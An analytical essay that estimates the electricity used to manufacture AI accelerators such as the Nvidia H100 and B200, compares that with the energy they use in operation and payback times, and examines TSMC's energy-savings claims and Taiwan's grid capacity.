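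Whether energy per wafer or energy per transistor matters more depends on what designers do with the extra transistors a newer node provides. If a company makes the same chip on the newer node, it needs less silicon and benefits from any fall in energy per transistor. A company that wants the most powerful processor possible will fill the available area again. On any node, the largest die that a standard EUV scanner can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 mm, or 8.6 square centimetres. The energy used to make a chip of that size rises with the energy per wafer, however many transistors the chip contains.

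### How far off could the estimate be?

*CarbonClarity* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates the uncertainty in the carbon emissions from making chips. It starts with imec's energy figures, adjusts them for the efficiency gains that TSMC reports as each node matures, and combines the results with ranges for yield, process gases and the carbon intensity of the grid. For a 7 nm chip, the average is 2.52 kg of CO2 per square centimetre, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 4.13 kg, about 1.6 times the average. Energy per area is the largest source of uncertainty.

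Most of the spread in energy comes from the age of the node. TSMC's 28 nm process, for instance, became 2.6 times as energy-efficient within three years of entering mass production. Chen and colleagues assume a chip is equally likely to have been made in any of these years, which makes sense when its production date is unknown. Knowing the date should reduce the uncertainty.

More seriously, their method can't detect errors in the imec figures it starts from, and those figures have changed. Chen and colleagues note that imec's carbon estimates for individual nodes differed by a factor of up to 1.45 between 2020 and 2023.

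A reasonable range for a leading-edge wafer is 1,600 to 3,200 kWh of electricity, or 2.3 to 4.5 kWh per square centimetre. The lower end is imec's N3 figure without grid losses, and the upper end is what an 80-layer wafer would use at TSMC's 2023 rate. The most likely values lie between imec's central figure of 2,010 kWh and the 2,780 kWh that an 80-layer wafer would use at TSMC's latest rate.

The energy used per wafer could be well above this range in a node's first year of production. If the node improved as fast as N3 did, a wafer that takes 2,800 kWh in the second year would have taken 4,200 kWh in the first (2,800 × 1.5).

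The range also covers only the fab's electricity. The full embodied energy is higher because suppliers use energy to grow the silicon crystal and purify the chemicals. In imec's N3 example with gas treatment, materials and waste account for 19% of the emissions, but the published breakdown doesn't show how much energy that represents.

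## How much energy goes into making one AI accelerator?

Making one Nvidia H100 takes about 220 kWh of electricity, or about 400 kWh including its share of the electricity used to make its server. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two. Newer accelerators take more energy to make, but the H100 is a useful example because so much about it is public.

### Adding up the parts

TSMC makes the H100's processor as a single die of 814 square millimetres, on a 4 nm process from the same family as N5. About 60 of these dies fit on a wafer. The Murphy model, a common way to estimate yield, treats defects as landing at random:

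yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)²

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an imec study, assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre. For the H100, AD is then 0.814 and the yield is 47%, or 28 perfect dies per wafer. Nvidia can sell more than 28 because the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die, so a few can be faulty. A middle estimate is 39 working dies per wafer, with a pessimistic case of 28 and an optimistic case of 48. The 4 nm process is simpler than N3, so 2,000 kWh per wafer is a reasonable middle value. Each working die then takes about 51 kWh (2,000 ÷ 39).

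The memory probably takes about twice as much. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, by the researcher Alex de Vries, lists five HBM stacks in an H100, each with eight memory dies on top of a base die. If each of these 45 dies measures about 1.1 square centimetres, their total area is six times that of the processor, and about 580 dies would fit on a wafer. If 85% of the dies work, and each of the nine in a stack has a 99% chance of bonding properly (the rate Watson and colleagues assume), about 450 dies per wafer end up in a working stack (580 × 0.85 × 0.99⁹).

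The energy used to make a memory wafer is the least well supported input. Memory has fewer layers of wiring than an advanced processor, so the middle case assumes 1,000 kWh per wafer, slightly more than the figure of about 910 kWh that imec's model gives for a 28 nm processor wafer. That comes to 100 kWh for the H100's memory (1,000 × 45 ÷ 450).

The processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Interposers have only a few layers, so making a wafer of them should take a few hundred kWh. De Vries uses a figure of 9 H100s per packaging wafer, while Scope3 gives 29. The higher number is more plausible, because de Vries also cites estimates of 450,000 Blackwell accelerators from 32,000 packaging wafers, or about 14 per wafer. A Blackwell package is larger than an H100's, so one wafer should serve more than 14 H100s.

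If the finished package fails, the manufacturer loses the processor and all the memory. De Vries assumes that 99% of packages work. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, assumes 98% in *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Advanced AI Chips*. If each of the six parts on the interposer had a 1% chance of a bad connection, only 94% of packages would work.

The best source for the circuit board, cooling parts and assembly is Nvidia's carbon footprint for the H100, which lists 39 kg of CO2e per GPU for the parts and 14 kg for assembly. Electricity may cause only some of these emissions, because smelters and metal shops burn a lot of fuel directly. The three cases assume that electricity causes a quarter, half and all of the emissions, and that each kWh of electricity emits 0.5 kg of CO2e.

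The server also needs processors, memory and power supplies. Google's footprint for one of its servers implies about 100 kg of CO2e per accelerator for these parts. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a French supercomputer, estimates 1,400 kg for a server with four H100s, or 350 kg per GPU. If eight GPUs shared the same server, that would fall to 175 kg per GPU. If half of the emissions come from electricity, and each kWh emits 0.5 kg, then each kilogram of the total footprint corresponds to 1 kWh of electricity.

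| Part of one H100 | Low (kWh) | Middle (kWh) | High (kWh) | Inputs (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | 33 | 51 | 114 | 1,600 / 2,000 / 3,200 kWh per wafer; 48 / 39 / 28 working dies |
| HBM, 45 dies | 66 | 100 | 171 | 700 / 1,000 / 1,600 kWh per wafer; 475 / 450 / 420 usable dies |
| Interposer | 5 | 12 | 25 | 150 / 300 / 500 kWh per wafer; 29 / 25 / 20 interposers |
| Failed packages | 1 | 3 | 20 | 99% / 98% / 94% of packages work |
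| Assembly | 7 | 14 | 28 | 14 kg of CO2e; a quarter / half / all from electricity |
| Board, cooling and other parts | 20 | 39 | 78 | 39 kg of CO2e; same shares |
| **Accelerator** | **132** | **219** | **436** | |
| Share of the server | 100 | 175 | 350 | 100 / 175 / 350 kg of CO2e; half from electricity |
| **Accelerator and server share** | **232** | **394** | **786** | |

The high case uses the worst-case value for every input, so the true figure is unlikely to be that high. But the silicon rows leave out the energy that the fab's suppliers use, which could add tens of kWh.

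### Does this agree with Nvidia's figures?

Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives a footprint of 1,312 kg of CO2e for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kg per GPU, counting emissions from raw materials to the factory gate. The consultancy WSP did the calculation and a third party reviewed it. Nvidia's published footprint for the equivalent board with eight of its newer B200 GPUs is 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU.

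| kg of CO2e per board | H100 | Share | B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 546 | 42% | 1,123 | 49% |
| Processors and other chips | 332 | 25% | 643 | 28% |
| Cooling parts | 230 | 18% | 267 | 12% |
| Other parts | 84 | 6% | 109 | 5% |
| Assembly | 113 | 8.6% | 127 | 5.6% |
| Transport of materials | 5 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **1,312** | | **2,274** | |

Electricity causes only part of the H100's 164 kg of emissions. If it caused all of them, at 0.5 kg per kWh, the total would be about 330 kWh. A 50% share gives 164 kWh, and the 72% share that imec reports for an N3 wafer gives 236 kWh. The middle estimate of 219 kWh falls between these two.

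Comparing only the silicon is fairer, since the estimate uses Nvidia's figures for the other parts. Memory and other chips account for 110 kg per GPU. At a 72% share, that is 158 kWh, close to the 166 kWh in the middle case for the processor, memory, interposer and failed packages. The match is encouraging, but the two figures are not independent, because Nvidia also used imec's data for emissions from chip fabrication.

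The ceiling of 330 kWh is not firm either, because much of the world's HBM comes from South Korea. In an example from Meta's ACT3 software, Lee and colleagues changed the assumed location of manufacture for a server's chips from Taiwan to South Korea, and emissions fell by a third because the electricity was cleaner. If the H100's memory was made with electricity a third cleaner than 0.5 kg per kWh, its 68 kg of emissions could represent up to 204 kWh instead of 137. That would raise the ceiling for the whole accelerator to about 395 kWh, still below the high case.

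Greenpeace's estimates offer a check that starts from electricity instead of emissions. bne IntelliNews' *Chipping point* reports that, by these estimates, making AI chips used 218 million kWh in 2023 and nearly 984 million in 2024. De Vries's appendix estimates that about 1.25 million accelerators were made in 2023 and 4.01 million in 2024, which gives 174 kWh per accelerator in 2023 and 245 in 2024. These figures cover the processor, HBM and packaging but not the server. The 2023 figure, which covers a mix of H100s and older A100s, is close to the middle case's 180 kWh for the H100's silicon and assembly. Some of the 2024 accelerators had much more memory. De Vries may have the number of accelerators wrong, but that matters little here because he used the same number to calculate total electricity use.

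### Why memory takes so much

An accelerator spends much of its time moving data between the processor and memory, so designers add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep the processor from waiting for data. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM and the B200 has 180 GB. Memory accounts for 60% of the increase in emissions between the two boards (577 of 962 kg).

HBM also takes more silicon per bit than conventional memory. Micron, one of the three big memory makers, says that each bit of HBM it makes means giving up three bits of conventional memory, according to interface. If both kinds of wafer take the same energy to make, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much energy as a gigabyte of conventional memory.

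Memory makers are cutting emissions per gigabyte, but the amount of memory in each accelerator is growing faster. Nvidia's figures work out to 0.85 kg of CO2e per GB of memory on the H100 board and 0.78 on the B200 board, a fall of 9%, while capacity per GPU rose 125%. At SK hynix, emissions per gigabyte across all its chips fell by a third between 2021 and 2024, according to The Star's *Meeting surging demand for AI memory chips has a climate cost* (2026). Even if HBM improved that much with each generation, doubling the capacity would still raise memory emissions per GPU. Nvidia's GB300 already has 288 GB per GPU.

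The server's own memory can also matter. Google's engineers found that manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled between two generations of its TPU accelerators, the v5e and the v6e, mainly because the server's ordinary memory tripled from 512 to 1,536 GB (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, 2025).

TechInsights' *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) forecasts that the average AI GPU will contain about 250 HBM dies by 2030, roughly six times as many as in 2025. It also forecasts that making an average unit will emit more than one tonne of CO2e by 2029, nearly seven times as much as making an H100. If electricity causes half of that tonne, making the unit would take about 1,000 kWh. This is a commercial forecast about products that mostly don't exist yet, and a unit in 2029 may do the work of many H100s. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact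 number, because memory makers are already building taller stacks. TechInsights' *Hybrid Bonding* forecasts up to 24 dies per stack by the end of the decade, which could more than triple the emissions from making a stack. Nearly all of the increase would come from the extra dies rather than from bonding them together.

A larger accelerator can still take less energy to make relative to the computing it does. Nvidia advertises a 24% reduction in embodied emissions per calculation from the H100 board to the B200 board. The B200 board's total embodied emissions are 73% higher, but it does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second.

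### What happens when designers split the processor

Chiplets are small dies that work together as one processor. Their main advantage is higher yield. Each compute die in AMD's MI300X accelerator measures 115 square millimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the Murphy model predicts a yield of 89% for these dies, compared with 47% for the H100's large die. A defect in a small die also wastes much less silicon.

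But chiplets need more connections, and every connection can fail. Watson and colleagues modelled a GPU similar to the MI300X, with eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle communication, next to eight HBM stacks. The memory dies caused 53% of the GPU's embodied emissions, and the processor and other logic dies caused 28%. Each HBM stack had 12 memory dies and a base die, so with a 99% success rate for each die, 88% of stacks worked (0.99¹³). Mounting the 12 finished stacks (eight of memory and four of logic) on the interposer added another 11% chance of failure. By then, the package contained nearly all its silicon, so these late failures wasted a lot of it.

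The researchers then doubled the computing dies and the memory in two ways. The first design spread them out on an interposer twice as large. Embodied emissions rose by 141%, or 20% per unit of computing capacity (2.41 ÷ 2). Only 43.5% of the larger interposers were usable, and with 24 HBM stacks to attach, 79% of packages worked. The second design put a second layer of compute dies on the first and used 12 taller HBM stacks of 16 dies each. Emissions rose by 89%, which is about 5% less per unit of computing capacity than before the doubling. The taller stacks failed more often, but the design had fewer connections to the interposer and fewer communication dies.

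Stacking therefore seems to be the better way to grow, at least for energy. The result depends on the assumption that every connection has the same 1% failure rate. The model ignores the risk that thinner dies in a 16-high stack will warp or crack, and the emissions from thinning them. Heat is also harder to remove from stacked processors. The spread-out design ran the test workloads 7–13% faster, which makes up for part of its higher emissions.

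Silicon area can be a poor guide when designs differ this much. According to TechInsights, the MI300X contains over 40 square centimetres of silicon and Nvidia's Blackwell just under 20, but making the Blackwell emits only about 20% less CO2e. This is probably because its two huge dies have lower yields, while some of the MI300X's silicon comes from older, simpler processes.

### What did researchers actually measure?

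For *More than Carbon* (2025), the most hands-on study, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues took apart broken 40 GB A100s, the H100's predecessor, from cloud companies. They weighed the components, dissolved chip packages in hot sulphuric acid and measured the exposed dies with a caliper. They also ground up most of the components to find out which metals they contained. They estimate emissions of 127.6 kg of CO2e per GPU up to the factory gate, about 82% of it from the processor and memory.

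These measurements are useful for studying mining and toxic waste, but they add little to an estimate of energy use. Correcting the metal content changed the carbon footprint by less than 2%. The emissions per square centimetre of silicon, which affect the footprint far more, came from a commercial database called Negaoctet. Using imec's data for the processor and memory instead changed the result for those parts by around 50%.

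Falk and colleagues also conclude that their result confirms an earlier estimate of 150 kg, because the two are close. This is weak support, since the original source of the 150 kg figure called it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value", as Schneider and colleagues note.

Google had better information about its own chips. Schneider and colleagues knew the die sizes, yields, process nodes and countries of production for its TPUs, and had suppliers' data on the cooling parts. They relied on imec's model of a fab for the wafers.

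Nvidia says suppliers provided data for over 92% of the H100 board by weight. This measure is misleading because heatsinks are heavy and chips are light. The memory and other chips cause two-thirds of the board's emissions but probably make up a small part of its 24 kg. Nvidia collected some data from its chip suppliers, but the summary doesn't separate that data from imec's figures.

ACT3 takes the least detailed approach. It multiplies a processor's area by a standard figure for its node, divides by the yield and adds an allowance for packaging. For memory, it multiplies the capacity by a standard figure per gigabyte. Users can enter Nvidia's total for the H100 board as a fixed number, so ACT3 can't be used to check that total.

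The four methods therefore differ most in the quality of their information about the accelerator's design. For the energy needed to process a wafer, they mostly rely on models and databases, and three of them use imec's data.

The studies also count different equipment. The supercomputer study adds a server with only four GPUs to Nvidia's figure. *Green500* (2026) covers a whole cluster of H100s, including its network, storage and spare parts. It reports 23 grams per GPU-hour over six years of constant use, or about 1,210 kg per GPU (0.023 kg × 52,560 hours).

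| What the figure includes | kg of CO2e per accelerator |
|---|---|
| A100 card | 128 |
| H100 and its share of the board | 164 |
| TPU v5e and its share of the tray | 187 |
| TPU v5e and its share of the tray and server | 285 |
| H100 and its share of a four-GPU server | 514 |
| H100 and its share of a cluster | 1,210 |

The H100's footprint is more than seven times as large when measured for the cluster as for the board, although the accelerator is the same. The TPU v5e has a higher figure than the H100 despite having only 16 GB of HBM, partly because its tray includes an enclosure and a network card. The TPU figures in the table leave out transport to the data centre, which would add 59 kg per chip. Google flies many of the parts across the Pacific, and that energy comes from jet fuel.

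### The range for later calculations

Making an H100 and its share of the board takes 130 to 440 kWh of electricity, with a middle value of 220 kWh. Including a share of the server raises the range to 230 to 790 kWh, with a middle value of about 400 kWh. The first range is the one to compare with the electricity used by the accelerator alone, and the second with the electricity used by a whole server. Neither includes the data centre building, the network or separate storage.

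Making a B200, excluding the server, should take about 380 kWh if the energy rises in line with Nvidia's carbon footprints (219 × 2,274 ÷ 1,312). The same scaling gives a range of 230 to 760 kWh.

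## How long must an accelerator run to use as much energy as its manufacture?

An H100 that runs constantly uses as much electricity in about 12 days as it took to make. Idle time, or a broader definition of manufacture, can extend this to several weeks. An accelerator that draws less power, such as Google's TPU v5e, takes about ten weeks. Since accelerators stay in service for years, nearly all of the energy goes into running them.

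A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. An accelerator generates no energy, so payback for a chip needs a different definition, and two are useful. Energy break-even time is how long an accelerator runs before it has used as much energy as it took to make. Replacement payback time applies only when a more efficient chip takes over work from an older one, and is how long the new chip runs before it has saved as much energy as it took to make.

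### Energy break-even time

The calculation is a single division:

energy break-even time = embodied energy ÷ running power

Nvidia gives 5,600 W as the typical power consumption of a board with eight H100s, or 700 W per GPU. Adding 10% for cooling brings this to 0.77 kW per GPU. If an H100 took 220 kWh to make, it uses that much energy in 286 hours of running (220 ÷ 0.77).

The rest of the server also draws power. Schneider and colleagues' measurements of Google's TPU machines in use show that the machines drew, on average, 1.6 to 2.2 times as much power as their accelerators alone. If the rest of the server and the cooling together double the H100's 700 W, the total is 1.4 kW.

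| What runs | Power | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.77 kW | 7 days (130 kWh) | 12 days (220 kWh) | 24 days (440 kWh) |
| H100 and its share of the server | 1.4 kW | 7 days (230 kWh) | 12 days (400 kWh) | 24 days (790 kWh) |

The two rows match because adding the server nearly doubles both the energy used in manufacture and the power.

These times may be too short, because 700 W is the H100's rated maximum and few accelerators run at full power all the time. Google's measurements of a different chip, the TPU v5e, give a more realistic picture. The chip and its share of the server drew 146 W on average, or about 161 W with cooling. Making them emitted 285 kg of CO2e, which corresponds to about 285 kWh at the rate used for the H100's server (1 kWh per kg). At 161 W, the TPU takes 1,770 hours, or 74 days, to use that much energy. This is six times as long as the H100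 takes, because the TPU draws about a ninth of the power but takes more than two-thirds as much energy to make.

### What could make it longer?

Idle accelerators still use electricity, so halving the time they work less than doubles the time they take to break even. Falk and colleagues assume that an A100 draws 400 W in training and 85 W when idle. If an H100 idles at the same fraction of its full power and works half the time, it breaks even after 20 days instead of 12. If it sat idle throughout, it would break even after 56 days. Whole machines save even less by idling. Google's use about 60% of their average power when idle.

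Break-even time is therefore a poor measure of whether an accelerator was worth making. A chip that works half the time breaks even only eight days later than one that works all the time, but making it took twice as much energy per hour of useful work.

A shorter life raises manufacturing's share of the total energy but doesn't change the break-even time. At 1.4 kW, an H100 and its share of the server use about 73,600 kWh in six years, so the 400 kWh used to make them is 0.5% of the total. If the owner scraps them after three years, the share is 1.1%, and after one year it is 3.2%.

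A broader definition of manufacture makes more difference. The *Green500* footprint for a whole cluster, including its network and storage, was 1,210 kg of CO2e per H100. Building the data centre adds about 0.4 kg for each watt that a server draws, based on Google's estimates and with the building's emissions spread over its long life. For an H100 server, that would be about 510 kg per GPU. If 1 kg again corresponds to 1 kWh, the total is 1,720 kWh and the break-even time is 51 days. This is probably an overestimate, because the network and storage also draw power, and much of the energy used to make steel and cement is not electricity.

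The energy used to make the fab's own tools is a smaller addition. *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2008) put it at 2,500 MJ per wafer, spread over ten years of production. That was 35% of the 7,100 MJ that the fab used to process each wafer. The same proportion of the H100's 166 kWh of silicon and packaging losses would add 58 kWh, which a server uses in less than two days. The study's wafer was on a 130 nm process, and a modern fab's tools cost far more, so the proportion may have changed. Even if it were three times as high, the break-even time would rise by only about five days.

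### Why chips once took more energy to make than to use

For many years, the best-known study of this question reached the opposite conclusion. Williams, Ayres and Heller (2002), in *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip*, calculated that a 32 MB memory chip in a home computer took far more energy to make than it would ever use. The title refers to the weight of fossil fuel and chemicals needed to make and run a 2-gram chip. News outlets and journals including the BBC, *Nature* and the *Financial Times* covered the study, according to United Nations University's *Microchip has macro impact on environment, UNU study finds* (2003).

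The chip drew 0.3 W, and its owner used the computer for two hours a day over four years. In that time the chip used 0.88 kWh (0.3 W × 2,920 hours). Making it took about 41 MJ of primary energy, equivalent to 3.9 kWh of electricity at the study's rate of 10.7 MJ per kWh. At two hours a day, the chip would have needed nearly 18 years to use that much electricity.

In the published results, the use phase accounts for 27% of the energy, or about 15 MJ. The stated assumptions give only 9.4 MJ (0.88 kWh at 10.7 MJ per kWh). Correcting this lowers the use phase's share to 18% and strengthens the study's conclusion.

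The result depended heavily on those two hours a day. If the same chip had run day and night for four years, it would have used 10.5 kWh, and use would have accounted for 73% of its total energy. It would have used as much energy as its manufacture after about a year and a half.

That is still about 45 times as long as an H100 takes, because the H100 draws about 8 W per square centimetre of wafer used to make it, compared with 0.2 W for the memory chip. Manufacturing each product took roughly 2.5 kWh per square centimetre of wafer, counting defective dies and everything else in each estimate.

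Krishnan and colleagues reversed the 2002 result when they considered a Pentium 4 processor in an ordinary home computer. If it drew 6–8 W for three hours a day over three years, it would use 20–26 kWh, nearly eight times the energy needed to make it. They attributed the difference mainly to the much lower power of the memory chip in the 2002 study.

Both teams regarded their estimates of manufacturing energy as lower bounds, partly because they had little data on purifying chemicals. Williams and colleagues calculated that the fuel needed to make their chip would nearly double if every chemical took as much energy to purify as one of the compounds used to make silicon. That seems unlikely, since chip-grade purity adds only about 22% to the energy needed to make hydrogen peroxide, according to figures cited by Krishnan and colleagues.

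Use still accounts for the smaller part of a phone's footprint, as it did for the 2002 memory chip. Manufacture and other embodied sources cause 87% of a smartphone's emissions, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

### How do emissions divide between manufacture and use?

Most studies of accelerators report emissions instead of energy, and the split between manufacture and use can be quite different for the two. Falk and colleagues found that use caused about 87% of an A100's climate impact on the French grid, assuming that it ran at 400 W for three years. For the training of GPT-4 in Iowa, the share was 96.8%. The A100 used the same 10,500 kWh in both cases, but Iowa's electricity caused more emissions per kWh.

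Another of their measures, the depletion of fossil fuels and uranium, is closer to energy. Because it counts uranium, electricity from a nuclear grid doesn't come out near zero. By this measure, use accounted for 98.5% of the total in France and 96.2% in Iowa.

Google's figures depend on whether they credit the company for buying carbon-free electricity. Over six years, running the TPUs caused about 90% of their emissions at the grid's average rate, but about 70% after Schneider and colleagues credited Google for those purchases. For Ironwood, the newest chip in Jouppi and colleagues' comparison, the embodied share of emissions is about 8% without the credit and 23% with it.

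Cleaner electricity could make manufacture the larger source of emissions. Schneider and colleagues considered a future in which carbon-free sources met 90% of every Google data centre's demand, hour by hour. Running a TPU v6e would then cause only about 40% of its total emissions, although the chip would use as much electricity as before. Shares of emissions are therefore a misleading guide to whether there is enough power. The TPU v5e uses about 8,500 kWh in six years, and making it takes 285 kWh, about 3% of the combined total under either method of counting.

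### Replacement payback time

A new chip saves energy only if it takes over work that an older chip would otherwise have done. Suppose the new chip does *r* times as much work per hour as the old one. It can replace *r* old chips, so the power saved is the power of *r* old chips minus its own:

replacement payback time = E ÷ (*r* × P_old − P_new)

E is the energy used to make the new chip, and P_old and P_new are the power of the old and new chips. Dividing the top and bottom by *r* gives the same answer, expressed as the embodied energy for one old chip's worth of work divided by the power saved on that work. The old chip's embodied energy doesn't appear because nobody can recover it.

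Nvidia lists 16 petaflops for the H100 board and 36 for the B200 board at the same numerical precision, so *r* is 2.25. (A petaflop here is a million billion calculations per second.) An H100 draws 700 W and a B200 up to 1,000 W:

- 2.25 H100s draw 1,575 W, so replacing them with one B200 saves 575 W, or 633 W with cooling.
- A B200 takes about 380 kWh to make, so the payback time is 601 hours (380 ÷ 0.633), or 25 days.

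If making a B200 takes 230 to 760 kWh, the payback time is 15 to 50 days. It may be shorter if the owner replaces whole servers. Suppose the B200's share of its server takes as much energy to make and run as the H100's. The embodied energy then rises to 555 kWh, but the saving rises to 1.42 kW because each new server share replaces 2.25 old ones. The payback time is 16 days.

The speed advantage matters much more than the embodied energy:

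| Work done by one B200 | Power saved, with cooling | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 times that of an H100 | none | never |
| 1.5 times | 55 W | 288 days |
| 2.25 times (ratio of peak speeds) | 633 W | 25 days |
| 14.3 times (a tenth of the energy per task) | 9,900 W | 38 hours |

The last row uses Nvidia's projection that the B200 will be ten times as energy-efficient as the H100 at running the DeepSeek-R1 model. This is a vendor's figure for one model at one response speed, and most owners will probably see a smaller gain. The second row could apply to software that makes poor use of the new chip.

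Google's chips offer a check based on real workloads. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that Ironwood emits about 3.7 times less per calculation than the TPU v5p. At average grid emissions, for each kilogram emitted by running Ironwood, the older chips would emit about 3.65 kg to do the same work, so Ironwood saves 2.65 kg. Making Ironwood adds about 0.087 kg for each kilogram emitted by running it over six years (8% ÷ 92%). The savings therefore offset its embodied emissions after about 3.3% of its life (0.087 ÷ 2.65), or 72 days. This period is based on emissions, so it isn't directly comparable with the B200's 25 days, but both are a small part of a chip's life.

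If a company needs more computing anyway, the comparison is between buying B200s and buying more H100s. B200s take less energy to make for the same peak computing, so there is no extra manufacturing energy to recover through savings in use.

### Where does the saved power go?

The payback calculation assumes that the owner switches off the old chips and leaves the saved power unused, which would make little sense in a data centre short of power. Jouppi and colleagues write that designers now value performance per watt more than performance relative to total cost, because electricity for new data centres is hard to get.

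Suppose a data centre has 7.7 MW for its accelerators and their cooling, enough for 10,000 H100s at 0.77 kW each. The owner could do the same work with 4,444 B200s and save 2.8 MW. But the same 7.7 MW can run 7,000 B200s, which do the work of 15,750 H100s (7,000 × 2.25), or 58% more than before. An owner with a queue of customers will install all 7,000. The data centre then uses as much electricity as before, and fabs and other factories have used another 2.7 million kWh to make the chips (7,000 × 380).

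If the owner would otherwise have built a second data centre and filled it with H100s to do the extra work, the B200s save the electricity that centre would have used. If the extra work exists only because computing became cheaper, they save no electricity, though customers get more computing.

Early replacement also increases demand for chips. To keep 7,000 accelerators running, the owner buys 1,167 a year if it replaces them every six years and 2,333 if it replaces them every three, so fabs must make twice as many chips for the same data centre. Making the extra chips takes about 440,000 kWh a year, an average of 51 kW, which is less than 1% of the power the accelerators draw. Early replacement therefore reduces total electricity use even if the new chips are only slightly more efficient.

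Owners therefore have reason to keep old accelerators when chips are scarce and to replace them when power is scarce. When both are scarce, an owner might move the old chips to a site with spare power. That gets more work out of each wafer, but the old chips keep using electricity, so the new ones no longer save the electricity that was meant to offset their manufacture.

### Does each kWh used by TSMC save 11.8 kWh elsewhere?

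TSMC claims a much larger benefit, saying its high-performance computing products save about 11.8 kWh of electricity worldwide for every kWh used to produce them. The estimate comes from a centre at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which also estimates that products with TSMC chips saved 188 billion kWh in 2025 across six groups of "smart applications". That would be 6.5 kWh for each kWh of electricity TSMC used that year (188 ÷ 28.8).

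The claimed ratio has risen quickly. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* put it at 4 kWh for all the company's chips in 2020. TVBS News' *TSMC chips lead the way in energy savings and net-zero goals* reported an estimate of 6.8 kWh for high-performance computing, before the current 11.8 kWh.

This ratio leaves out the electricity that the chips use when they run, which is by far the largest part of an accelerator's energy use, so it is not a break-even time. TSMC uses about 63 kWh to make its parts of an H100, the processor die and the interposer. At 11.8 to 1, the claimed saving would be about 740 kWh, which the H100 and its share of the server use in 22 days. Unless the 11.8 kWh is net of the chips' own consumption, an accelerator that runs for years would use far more than it is supposed to save.

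ITRI's method looks at the whole economy, so it doesn't give a replacement payback time, which compares two chips doing the same work. In an earlier description of the model, TSMC says that a 1% rise in research spending by the information and communications industry goes with a fall of about 0.27–0.31% in energy consumption. This link doesn't prove that the research caused the fall, because heavy industry may have shrunk or moved abroad in the same years, or energy prices may have risen.

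The model must then assign TSMC a share of the saving. According to Creating Nanotech, ITRI's forecast of savings in 2030 used the company's share of the value of Taiwan's chip output, about 64%. If the 2025 estimate uses the same method, TSMC could raise its share of the savings by raising its prices. The makers of the sensors, software and machines in a smart factory could also claim the same kWh.

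TSMC's conversion to emissions is rough too. It says that saving 188 billion kWh avoided 89.09 million tonnes of CO2e, or 0.474 kg per kWh. TSMC uses the same figure for Taiwan's grid, although the savings are supposed to be worldwide.

Miriam Heller, a researcher on the 2002 microchip study, raised the underlying problem in an interview with Salon (2002). "What is the chip replacing?" she asked, and suggested a vacuum tube as one possibility. Almost any modern chip saves a lot of energy compared with vacuum tubes doing the same calculations. It may save a little compared with last year's chip, and it saves nothing compared with not doing the calculations at all.

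Some of the savings are surely real, since a chip that controls a motor or a building's heating can save many times the energy it took to make. But those savings happen wherever the motor or the building is, and TSMC's fabs still need their electricity in Taiwan.

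## Can Taiwan supply enough electricity for TSMC to keep expanding?

Taiwan can probably supply enough electricity for TSMC to keep expanding if it finishes its planned gas-fired power stations on time and tankers keep bringing the gas. The grid's spare capacity will be lowest around 2029. Clean electricity is much scarcer, and TSMC will probably miss its 2030 target for renewable power unless it signs more contracts.

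### How much of Taiwan's electricity does TSMC use?

TSMC used about 8.7% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025. TSMC reports that its Taiwan fabs used 2.94 billion kWh of renewable electricity, or 11.4% of their total, so the total was about 25.8 billion kWh (2.94 ÷ 0.114). Subtracting overseas use from TSMC's worldwide total of 28.8 billion kWh gives a similar result. Its sites abroad used 2.84 billion kWh, all of it renewable, which leaves about 26 billion kWh for Taiwan.

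Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned power company, expects the chip industry to use 52 billion kWh in 2026, or 17% of the island's electricity, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026). At that share, Taiwan as a whole would use about 306 billion kWh (52 ÷ 0.17). If demand grows by 2.5% in 2026, the average rate in the government's forecast, the 2025 total was about 298 billion kWh.

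- Taiwan sites only: 25.8 ÷ 298 = 8.7%
- All TSMC sites: 28.8 ÷ 298 = 9.7%

Some published shares of 9 or 10% use the worldwide total, which includes fabs in the United States, China and Japan that draw nothing from Taiwan's grid. The 8.7% is uncertain too, because Taipower's 17% is rounded, and the true share could be between 8.4% and 8.9%.

### How fast will demand grow?

Taipower expects the chip industry's electricity use to more than double by 2035. The table combines its forecast with the government's 2.5% growth rate for the whole island.

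| | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry's share | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| Chip industry (billion kWh) | 52 | about 81 | 110 |
| All of Taiwan (billion kWh) | about 306 | about 338 | 367 to 382 |

The estimate of Taiwan's total electricity use in 2035 is a range because it can be calculated in two ways. If chipmaking's 110 billion kWh is 30% of the total, the total is 367 billion kWh. If total use grows 2.5% a year, it reaches 382 billion. Either way, chipmaking accounts for most of the increase between 2026 and 2035, adding 58 billion kWh of Taiwan's additional 61 to 76 billion.

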